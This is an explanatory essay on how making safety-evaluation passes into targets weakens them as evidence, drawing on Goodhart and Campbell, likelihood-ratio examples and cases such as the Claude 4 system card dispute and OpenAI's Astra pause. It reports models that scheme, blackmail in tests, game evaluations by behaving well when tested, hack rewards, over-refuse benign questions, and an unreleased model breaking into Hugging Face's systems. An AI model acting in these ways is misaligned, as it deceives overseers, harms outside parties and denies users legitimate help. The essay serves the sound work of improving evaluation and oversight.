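# What happens to safety evaluations when passing them becomes a performance target

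## How safety evaluations come to be targets

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a dangerous ability, behaves badly, or will do harm if someone manipulates it. Companies such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude) run these evaluations before releasing a new model. They use the results to decide whether to release it, who may use it, and what protections it needs. Governments, customers and investors rely on the same results because few of them can examine a model themselves.

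A good result lets a product go on sale and a bad one may delay it, so the people who produce the results often have a stake in them. Schools, police forces and factories have long had the same problem, because a measurement can change its meaning once someone's pay, reputation or schedule depends on it. People disagree about how far this applies to AI safety. Some hold that a pass stops being evidence of safety once a company requires one. Others reply that a good test is worth aiming at because working to pass it makes a model safer. A third group thinks the design of the test matters less than whom the evaluators answer to.

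### What the tests look like

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of what it tends to do. In cybersecurity, evaluators may give a model some software and see whether it can find a flaw and write working code to exploit it. Anthropic reports results on several cyber tests, including ExploitBench and one that uses the Firefox web browser, in the system card (public safety document) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

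A refusal test measures how often a model declines requests from a list of harmful ones. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. They report that Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 80.6% of requests about violence and extremism.

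Behaviour tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues cite, a model plays text-based adventure games while the scoring records the lies it tells and the injuries it causes in pursuing its goals. Evaluators also build such tests from real incidents. The work described in OpenAI's job advert for a *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* includes mining past incidents and turning them into "repeatable safety signals".

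These tests differ in what counts as a pass and in the easiest way to get one. A model passes a refusal test with a high score, which trainers can raise by drilling it on similar requests. On a dangerous-capability test, a low score is a pass, and an evaluator can get one without changing the model by making a half-hearted attempt, with poor tools, few tries and little time.

### From test to release

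Developers usually publish in advance a policy that sets thresholds, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A threshold is a level of ability or risk at which the company commits to stronger protections. If the policy forbids release until the model achieves stated results, the threshold works as a release gate.

OpenAI took GPT-6 Astra through each step in public. Before the launch, OpenAI assessed the model in *Path to Astra* and found that it met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, the classification obliged OpenAI to add safeguards even for internal use, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything it did.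 OpenAI planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers first. It released the model on September 3, 2026, and announced the result and the stronger protections together in *Safety overview* (2026).

So the alarming test result changed the terms of the release without preventing it. The safety of the release then depended largely on whether the new safeguards worked, which also needed evaluation. By contrast, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its large jump in capability, offering it to a few partners for defensive security work. About two months later, it began selling a model of that class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Fable 5, hands certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic,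 told Axios that the company had first run internal evaluations, internal red-teaming (in which staff play the attacker) and adversarial testing by outsiders.

The last step is the system card, which can be very long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, puts that model's card at more than 200 pages. Companies tend to publish the card on launch day, so outside readers see the evidence after the decision to release the model. Cards can also change after publication. Nineteen days after release, OpenAI (2026) disclosed in the Astra card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, and had added Astra's results on the new versions. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but anyone comparing two models by their cards has to check that both were tested on the same versions.

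Every stage of a safety evaluation involves judgement. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing its own greater uncertainty after recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. No scoring rule determined that change. Relying on judgement lets evaluators use good sense, but it also leaves their decisions open to pressure.

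### Who gains from a pass

The people who train a model want it to reach users, and a failed evaluation means more work before it can. They also use evaluation results during training. An Anthropic job advert for an engineer on its evaluation platform describes a system that "directly influences our training decisions". In the OpenAI agent-safety role, the same researcher trains models and builds the measurements that show whether the training worked. This is a sensible way to fix faults quickly, but it makes the evaluation less independent of the training it measures.

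Testers inside the company benefit less directly from a pass. It spares them an argument with colleagues and a late night before a launch, but if the pass is false, they would be blamed for a scandal after release. Executives who decide on release gain revenue and a lead over competitors. The sums are large, as Axios reports that Fable 5 sells at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models.

Outside testers are not entirely independent of developers, because they need a developer's permission to see anything that is not already public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be agreeable, but the contracts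 alone do not show whether testers act on it.

### Pass rates and throughput

These interests can produce two kinds of target. A pass-rate target sets the share of evaluations that a model or team should pass, for instance that a model should refuse 95% of harmful requests. A throughput target sets how many models or products the evaluators should clear, or how quickly. People may be tempted to meet a pass-rate target by working on the items in the test or on the choice of items. An evaluator can meet a throughput target by checking less carefully, without changing any test.

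Throughput targets and pass-rate targets can each be formal or informal. A target is formal when it appears in a bonus plan, a performance review or a team's written goals, and informal when everyone works towards it even though no one's pay depends on it. A launch date is an informal throughput target. A stopping rule in training, under which engineers keep adjusting a model until its refusal score reaches a set figure, is an informal pass-rate target. It is perhaps the most direct kind of target, because the test result then determines what the finished model is.

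Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco put great weight on this last route in their 2026 essay, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*. In a school or a factory, people have to understand the test, devise a way round it and carry it out. In AI, they argue, benchmarks feed straight into the reward that a model learns to maximise, with no human in between. Their further claim that models adapt while evaluators are testing them is too strong as a description of ordinary practice, because a model's internal settings normally stay fixed during a test. Adaptation happens when developers use the results to train the next version. People are therefore part of the loop, though it can run fast and they need not intend any gaming.

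The form of the tests makes pass-rate targets easy to set. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or only on the proportion of items passed or failed. Such a figure fits neatly into a goal or a dashboard. It is a poor guide to harm, however, because it leaves out how often people make each sort of request. They propose a correction:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are in real use

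Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, so both categories would pass a 95% target. But self-harm made up about 5 in 10,000 of the real conversations studied, and hate or toxicity about 14 in 10,000. Multiplying these frequencies by the share of requests not refused gives roughly 1 unrefused request per 100,000 conversations for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxicity. This estimate ignores how serious each failure would be. A team that had to raise its average refusal rate would have no particular reason to start with the category where unrefused requests were most common.

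### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Writers on AI evaluation often invoke two "laws" from the 1970s. Both began as more modest claims than the slogans that now circulate.

Around 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money in the British economy and variables such as income and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971, since it seemed that interest rates alone could control the amount of money. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes deposits that earn interest. It held up for the narrower measure. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls noticing that in most developed countries the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for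 the measure the central bank had chosen.

Goodhart's law began as what Charles Goodhart calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Sydney. Its better-known wording, which he repeats in a first-person encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He also describes the line there as a throwaway, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It is stronger than Goodhart's because it states as a rule without exceptions what he described as a tendency.

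In Goodhart's case, the statistics failed without any cheating. He attributes much of the failure to banks that were newly free to compete and attracted money by offering much better interest on deposits. People responded to the new conditions, and the old statistics no longer described their behavior. The parallel for a safety test would be a refusal score that tracks real harm fairly well among models whose developers had never looked at the test, but less well among models trained with the test in view. In the same entry, Goodhart adds that authorities like to show they have met the targets they set, and may go easy on those they regulate when they see them manipulating the figures. Similarly, an evaluator can want a model to pass as much as its trainer does.

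The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed two laws in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979, drafted by the mid-1970s), a paper about government programmes and the people who assess them. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people face to falsify or bend it, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". With the second law, Campbell goes beyond Goodhart by claiming that the work itself gets worse, as well as the number.

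In Campbell's example from policing, pressure to solve a larger share of crimes damaged both the statistic and the justice done. Officers in some American police departments could improve the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which, one researcher believed, the burglar had not committed. Campbell also describes an employment office whose position is closer to that of safety evaluators. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff gave quick and ineffective interviews. When managers rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, which is something like a pass rate, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help.

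Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal, and he still saw uses for measurement. He thought school tests might be good indicators where teachers were aiming at general competence. He also thought the census and the cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion, and urged researchers to find out why. He advised evaluators to judge policies and refuse to judge individuals, partly because people who fear for their careers will sabotage the evaluation.

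### What companies publish about measuring safety staff

There is very little public information about how a manager will rate the person who gets the job, which is the point that matters most. The main public sources are job adverts, which describe duties and pay ranges much more fully.

Job postings for safety staff often mention time pressure. Anthropic seeks a *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards*, to get a model's protections ready for launch amid "aggressive timelines" and to drive "go/no-go calls" on deployment. OpenAI wants its *Program Manager, Safety*, whose work includes tracking safety reviews, to have a record of delivering complex projects "against tight deadlines". Under OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* posting, evaluations must be "scalable across rapid product cycles" and directly inform launch decisions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this post also covers setting the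 risk thresholds, so one office is involved in the tests, the pass mark and the advice on release.

Other passages suggest that Anthropic cares about the quality of its safety evaluations, not only about passing them. Its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* asks for someone who will report unexpected changes in a model's behaviour and keep the tests "unsaturated", that is, hard enough that new models do not all get top marks. The job in *Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals* is to check whether the company's own systems catch misuse.

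The Anthropic launch post comes with equity and "may include incentive compensation", but gives no criteria for earning it. The OpenAI safety posts offer salary and equity. Equity gives staff a financial interest in successful releases, though a disaster would also reduce its value. None of these adverts includes a target for the share of tests passed or the number of models cleared. This is weak evidence that no such targets exist, since employers seldom put review criteria or bonus formulas in a job advert.

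Most of the evidence about formal targets has to come from other fields, where researchers have been able to see what people's pay and ratings depended on. The evidence from AI companies mostly concerns informal targets, namely launch dates and the scores developers watch while training models.

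## The view that a pass stops being evidence once it is required

A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have failed. According to this view, a company that requires a pass makes an unsafe model less likely to fail, because everyone involved then works on turning failures into passes, and the easiest way to do so may leave the model as dangerous as before. This doesn't require dishonesty, because most good engineers fix each fault a test finds and stop when it finds no more.

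The argument is easiest to follow in numbers. The evidential value of a pass is the ratio

P(pass | safe) ÷ P(pass | unsafe)

or the probability that a safe model passes, divided by the probability that an unsafe one does. Multiplying the odds of safety before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. At a ratio of 1 the odds do not move.

Suppose safe models pass a test suite 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time. A safe model is then 95 ÷ 20 = 4.75 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If a company initially thinks its model is as likely to be safe as not, a pass raises the odds that it is safe from 1:1 to 4.75:1, and the company's confidence from 50% to 83%.

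Now the company makes a pass a condition of release. Whenever a model fails, engineers train it on the failed items and others like them, until unsafe models pass 80% of the time. The ratio of the safe models' pass rate to the unsafe models' drops to 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, so a pass now raises the company's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to only 54%. The overall pass rate has climbed from 57.5% to 87.5%, which would look like progress.

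The example assumes that patching never makes an unsafe model safe. If it sometimes does, the starting confidence should be higher than 50%. It would have to reach 80% for a pass under the new regime to leave the company as confident as a pass under the old one. Much of the disagreement about targets is over whether real fixes can make up for a loss of confidence that large.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on testing models for hidden bad aims, compares the problem to a poster that promises a million pounds to the first person who asks for it in French. A passer-by who speaks no French can have a chatbot translate the request and collect the money, so the winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street. The essay argues that a detector keeps more of its value when it is used only to accept or reject finished models than when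 models are trained against it. Even then, passing a weak test provides little assurance when aligned models are rare. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned ones are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

### Trying again until something passes

A company can also weaken a test without training on any of its items, by retrying until the model passes. If an unsafe model passes 20% of the time, its chance of passing at least once in five independent tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once, so the ratio of the safe model's pass rate to the unsafe model's falls from 4.75 to about 1.5. A pass then raises a 50% prior probability that the model is safe to only 60%.

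Most of the damage comes from reporting only the success. A full record of one pass and four failures would count overwhelmingly against the model, since a safe model would hardly ever produce it. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. But a stable flaw will show up on every rerun of the same test, and successive snapshots of one model (copies saved during training) resemble each other, so five attempts may raise an unsafe model's chance of passing by less than calculated.

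Testing each prompt only a few times can also hide failures, and an evaluator under a throughput target has an obvious reason to stop early. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) imitated ordinary benchmark practice by collecting no more than three answers to each prompt. Even for a model with a relatively high failure rate, about two-thirds of the prompts produced no failures, because the failures were concentrated in a small set of unstable prompts. If a prompt draws a harmful answer one time in twenty, three tries will miss it 86% of the time.

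Some passes are weak evidence even before anyone makes passing a target. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces no harmful output in 520 trials, and compares a true harm rate of 1 in 2,000 with one of 1 in 1,000. The clean record is only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, which would raise a 50% prior on that rate to about 56%. A single harmful output in those trials would favor the higher rate somewhat more strongly, by a factor of 1.54. But the clean record nearly rules out a harm rate as high as 1 in 100, so the strength of this evidence depends on which harm rate people are worried about.

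The problem is worse when a model misbehaves only if a request contains a rare trigger, because it acts like a safe model on all other requests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives the chance that m random test queries include at least one trigger as 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ, where ε is the share of queries that contain one. If 1 in every 10,000 queries contains a trigger, a thousand random queries will miss it about 90% of the time. The paper proves that no analysis of the answers can fully make up for this, though the proof applies to evaluators who sample at random, not to those who search for triggers.

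In practice nobody knows the true ratios. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case from Google DeepMind, a structured argument that its models could not scheme effectively against their overseers. The reviewers considered using likelihood ratios to weigh the test results, but published none because the inputs were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. They used verbal grades instead, and found only weak support for the claim that the models lacked the stealth of top human experts in real use. The percentages in the worked example are invented, so they show how a requirement could make a pass uninformative, but not how far that has happened at any company.

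### Effort moves to what counts

Economists have a standard account of why people neglect what nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe an employer and a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker's pay is

pay = fixed wage + α × measured result

where α is the strength of the bonus. In the version that matters most here, the worker's tiredness depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task costs as much as an hour on another. An extra hour on the measured task earns a bonus and an extra hour on the unmeasured one earns nothing. Any positive bonus, however small, then draws all of the worker's effort to the measured task.

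Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it among tasks as the employer asks. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom write penalties for lateness into contracts with builders, even though delays are common and annoying. A builder racing a deadline would skimp on care and good advice, which are hard to write into a contract. Critics of paying teachers by test scores made the same argument.

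A safety evaluator has a similar pair of tasks. Scheduled tests before a launch are easy to count. It is harder to measure the search for failures that nobody has thought to list, and a careful search that finds nothing can look on paper as if no work was done. If the evaluator is rated on the number of models cleared, the theory predicts that they will cut back on the search first. The same applies to a training team with a pass-rate target, because the target measures only performance on the test suite and not the work the suite leaves out.

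Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger when effort on it makes the unmeasured one easier. For example, an evaluator who writes a good test for deception may well learn where to look for deception that the test would miss. They also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weak ones. The model therefore doesn't imply that every target is harmful, and its harshest result depends on the tasks competing for the same hours and on one of them being impossible to measure.

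### Recent proofs about AI evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put an AI model in the worker's place. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Their main proof needs four assumptions: that good work has several dimensions, that evaluation captures fewer of them than there are, that training makes the model respond to evaluation, and that the model has limited resources. They then describe the model's behaviour as if it gave each quality a weight:

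weight on a measured quality = λ × reward + (1 − λ) × true worth

weight on an unmeasured quality = (1 − λ) × true worth

Here λ is the degree to which the score, rather than the designer's real aims, drives behaviour. At λ = 0.5, an unmeasured quality counts for half of what it should. Wang and Huang prove that such qualities get less effort than is ideal. Developers can inspect the program that assigns rewards, so before releasing a model they could in principle calculate which qualities it will neglect. Employers can rarely do this with staff.

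A fifth assumption concerns models that use tools, such as a browser or a code editor. Each tool can cause faults alone, and many pairs can cause faults together. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. As tools are added, the share of possible faults that the tests cover shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs.

The proof compares a trained model with an ideal one, so it does not show that training against tests makes a model less safe than it would be without that training. In the same framework, a model with more resources can improve on both measured and unmeasured qualities. Wang and Huang accept that the distortion shrinks when a neglected quality tends to improve along with a measured one. The result would not apply if tests covered every dimension, which they think is possible in formal verification (mathematical proof that software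 meets its specification) but unrealistic for general AI. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable models will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, study the developer's choices instead of the model's. They imagine an evaluator that announces how it will score models and a developer that then trains a model to score well. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If it publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else, even if no test questions leak. For example, knowing that the test covers requests about explosives in English is enough to make a developer neglect the same requests in Swahili.

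Their remedy is to draw the tasks at random and keep them private. A developer who cannot tell what will come up does best by preparing broadly, provided it believes that the evaluator might test the things it would otherwise neglect. The protection wears off as tasks come to light. In their model, the limit on the harm from specialising grows in proportion to

tasks revealed ÷ (tasks revealed + all tasks that matter)

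With 400 tasks that matter and 10 revealed each round, this fraction reaches one half after 40 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes each score noisier.

Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation built from the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam. The evaluator knew about tasks that drew on only four of eight underlying skills. When it never updated its tasks, the gap between what the developer optimised and what society wanted kept growing. When it looked for its blind spots and covered them, the gap rose at first and then shrank. The results were worst when the evaluator showed many tasks and rarely updated them, which the researchers describe as the default for many benchmarks. The simulated developers were not facing safety tests, and real developers may be slower to exploit what they learn. Keeping tests private also makes them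 harder for outsiders to check.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several different failures, and a fix for one may not help with another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimizing for a measure can stop it from tracking the goal.

The mildest variant is regressional. A measure equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who picks the highest score picks partly for luck. If a team saves twenty snapshots of a model and releases the one with the best refusal score, and chance accounts for half the variation in the scores, a winner four points above the average is really only about two points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone and describes this variant as the easiest to beat. People who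 know how noisy the measure is can discount the score to match.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. In a safety evaluation, a model whose refusals rise from 60% to 90% may have become better at recognising harmful requests. A further rise from 99% to 99.9% may come from refusing anything that mentions a poison, including a worried parent's question about a swallowed berry. The score keeps rising after it has stopped tracking safety, which is hard to predict from results in the lower range.

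In the causal variant, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose that models that politely refuse dangerous requests have usually had thorough safety training. An engineer who notices this pattern could train a model to refuse politely whenever a request resembles the test items. The score would go up, but the model would not have had the training that used to produce both the refusals and the safety. The item-by-item patching in the worked example is a failure of this kind.

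Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how, in April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on head-to-head comparisons. It briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different model to the public. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its rules as it expected. The ranking measured general quality, but a developer could submit a special version for a safety test in the same way. Ferrara compares such cases to Volkswagen's emissions software, which detected laboratory tests and made the engine run cleaner during them. The comparison extends to models that learn in training to behave differently when they detect a test, without anyone planning it.

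Incentives can also turn people into adversaries who game the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A bonus for each evaluation passed could tempt staff to add easy evaluations.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that, of the four variants, "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for release gates because noise weakens any test, whether or not someone has made it a target. The causal and adversarial variants come closer to the claim that the requirement itself weakens the test.

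El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of mismatches between measure and goal, with long tails (where extreme mismatches are less rare) favouring harm. The slogan that a target always ceases to be a good measure is therefore too simple. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic. They argue that some mismatch is unavoidable in general-purpose AI, that the harmful form is plausibly the default under strong pressure, and that nobody can tell in advance when further pressure will start to do harm. Evaluators might still notice the harm after it has begun if they have another measure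 that the pressure has not reached.

Selection over many generations of models can have a similar effect. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models whose beliefs each have a test score and a true effect. Repeated alignment testing could spread deceptive beliefs, which score well but do harm, through the whole population. The simulation shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens in real training.

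### The dispute over the Claude 4 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) included the company's first detailed alignment assessment. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist read it as describing a loop in which Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots during training, used the results to steer further training, and seemed to stop once enough of them came out well. Such a procedure guarantees that the released model passes most of the tests, since training would otherwise have continued, but it does not guarantee that the model is safe.

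Nostalgebraist argued that the loop could produce two kinds of unsafe model. One detects that it is being tested and behaves well in order to be released. The other has learned to avoid the particular misbehaviour in the tests but would still misbehave in situations they left out. A snapshot might also pass by luck while sharing the bad tendencies of related snapshots. Nostalgebraist's test for any reassuring result was to ask what Anthropic would have seen if the model had been deceptive, and for much of the card the answer seemed to be the same result. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found so much scheming in an early snapshot that it advised against releasing it even inside the company, but it had not tested the final model. Nostalgebraist did not believe that Claude Opus 4 was deceptive, but complained that little of this confidence came from the evidence in the card.

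Several of the report's authors replied that the assessment had relied mostly on techniques that changed as the work went on, including automated searches for prompts that would make the model misbehave, and much less on fixed sets of questions. They said they had made little or no attempt at a targeted fix for some faults. When the model resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, they chose not to train on similar scenarios because they did not understand the cause and thought the fix would be too narrow. They agreed that nostalgebraist's description fitted some more ordinary behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

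One author said that in practice the team kept going until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. In judging this, the team gave less weight to evaluations that had heavily informed training and more to others, but it had not deliberately held back any evaluation until the end. It also had results from earlier models and snapshots, and thought that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point.

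Their other main reply was that they had never offered the assessment as proof of safety. The case for release rested mostly on the claim that Claude Opus 4 was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. One of them had felt nervous while writing the assessment and wanted readers to be able to decide whether to be nervous too.

These replies answer much of the criticism. A search that changes its methods is harder to satisfy by patching known items, so an unsafe model should pass less often. Giving less weight to heavily used tests follows from the evidential-value formula. But the same authors conceded that a team that keeps working until its best search methods find nothing has also stopped on a pass, and the model it releases may have faults that those methods miss. They added that this problem sets in later than it does with a fixed test, and that they had not optimized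 this model very hard against the assessment.

The argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm has also become much harder to make. It may have been sound for a model released in May 2025, but GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in 2026. As companies become less able to rely on this argument, they have to rely more on tests of how their models behave.

Nostalgebraist, who preferred a held-out test that is kept away from training and run only on the finished model, acknowledged the difficulty of deciding what to do when the model fails. Developers will try to fix the fault and run the test again, and from then on they are using the test to guide their work. They can slow this down by running it rarely. Anthropic has since used a version of the idea in research on small open models, where three to five benchmarks for each alignment failure served as the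 score to improve and others were held out. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that developers should choose deliberately which measures to train on, because how well they can still measure alignment depends on the ones they leave out. Keeping a measure out of training may not fully protect it, though. In the preliminary experiments of *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, training against one detector sometimes made another less reliable.

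A different response is to examine the loop as well as the model it produces. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes that outsiders study intermediate snapshots, the rewards used in training, and what the developer did about each warning sign. They could then see how many attempts came before the pass and whether each fix addressed a cause or only a test item. Estimating how often an unsafe model would have passed requires this information, which a final score does not contain.

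## The view that a good test is worth aiming at

People who favour targets would see a training record that lists forty failures and forty fixes as evidence that testing works, though it may worry a sceptic. Testers find a fault, engineers fix it, and the public gets a model with one fewer fault. A company that hid the failures from its engineers would keep the test independent of training but leave the faults in the model.

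The gain can be real even when the test is flawed. Suppose a test suite covers 70% of the harmful requests a model will receive, and the model complies with 10% of harmful requests of every kind. Engineers then train it until it complies with only 1% of the requests the suite covers, while its behaviour on the rest stays the same. Its overall rate of compliance is now

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%

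The score is misleading because anyone who relies on the suite will believe the compliance rate is 1%, when it is actually 3.7%. But the true rate was 10% before the training, and the training would have done more harm than good only if it had raised compliance with the untested requests above 31%. A test can therefore become worse evidence while the model becomes safer. People who disagree about targets are sometimes arguing about different questions, one side about the test's value as evidence and the other about the model's safety.

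Supporters of targets also point out that safety work competes with other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that people neglect unrewarded work, and AI companies already measure revenue, users and scores on tests of ability. If companies dropped their safety targets, those other measures would remain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses this argument to justify a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls the list a "forcing function" for work that needs sacrifices from several teams and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

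One goal on that list concerned jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to becoming at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its defences against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, almost three months early. A team can't reach a target like this by going easy on the model, because it has to find failures to succeed. However, Anthropic itself judged whether it had matched the outsiders.

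The remaining argument is that companies should set numerical limits on risk months before launch. By launch day, customers are waiting and rivals may be about to release something similar, so a team that still has to decide how much risk is acceptable can be persuaded to accept more. If the company has already written down a limit, someone has to argue openly for ignoring it. This is a good argument for numerical limits, but the companies' release policies contain few of them.

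### How company thresholds work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" level, which calls for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which also calls for them during development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, as Astra could, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

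That definition contains no test score. OpenAI uses benchmarks and expert assessments to decide whether a model fits it, and then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document's clearer structure but objected that it is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards mostly don't specify a level of assurance.

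Anthropic had a firmer rule in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, under which it could release a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The current version, in force since July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the stricter industry list on its own.

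Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. In the most likely kind of race, several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless. Anthropic promises no delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. Crossing the threshold does require it to get an outside review of any risk report that it has heavily redacted.

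### Results that changed a decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required these safeguards for any model it could not yet place far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers as they appeared and blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also describes more than 100 security measures to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. One of them limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that the large weights file would take longer to steal.

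Anthropic had started preparing these measures before any of its models required them. This is good evidence that targets help, because the threshold led the company to do the work early. Anthropic also kept the option of removing the protections if later tests showed the model did not need them.

The better-known case is OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra in August 2026, which was reported as a halt. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, because of recent tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused only the internal Astra work that did not yet meet new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that many Astra workloads were still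 waiting to move to more secure systems. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, but the test result was only one reason. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later tied the two-week pause to that incident. The incident may well have been a bigger reason to stop training than the evaluation was. The large run restarted on August 28. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

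Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the new safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

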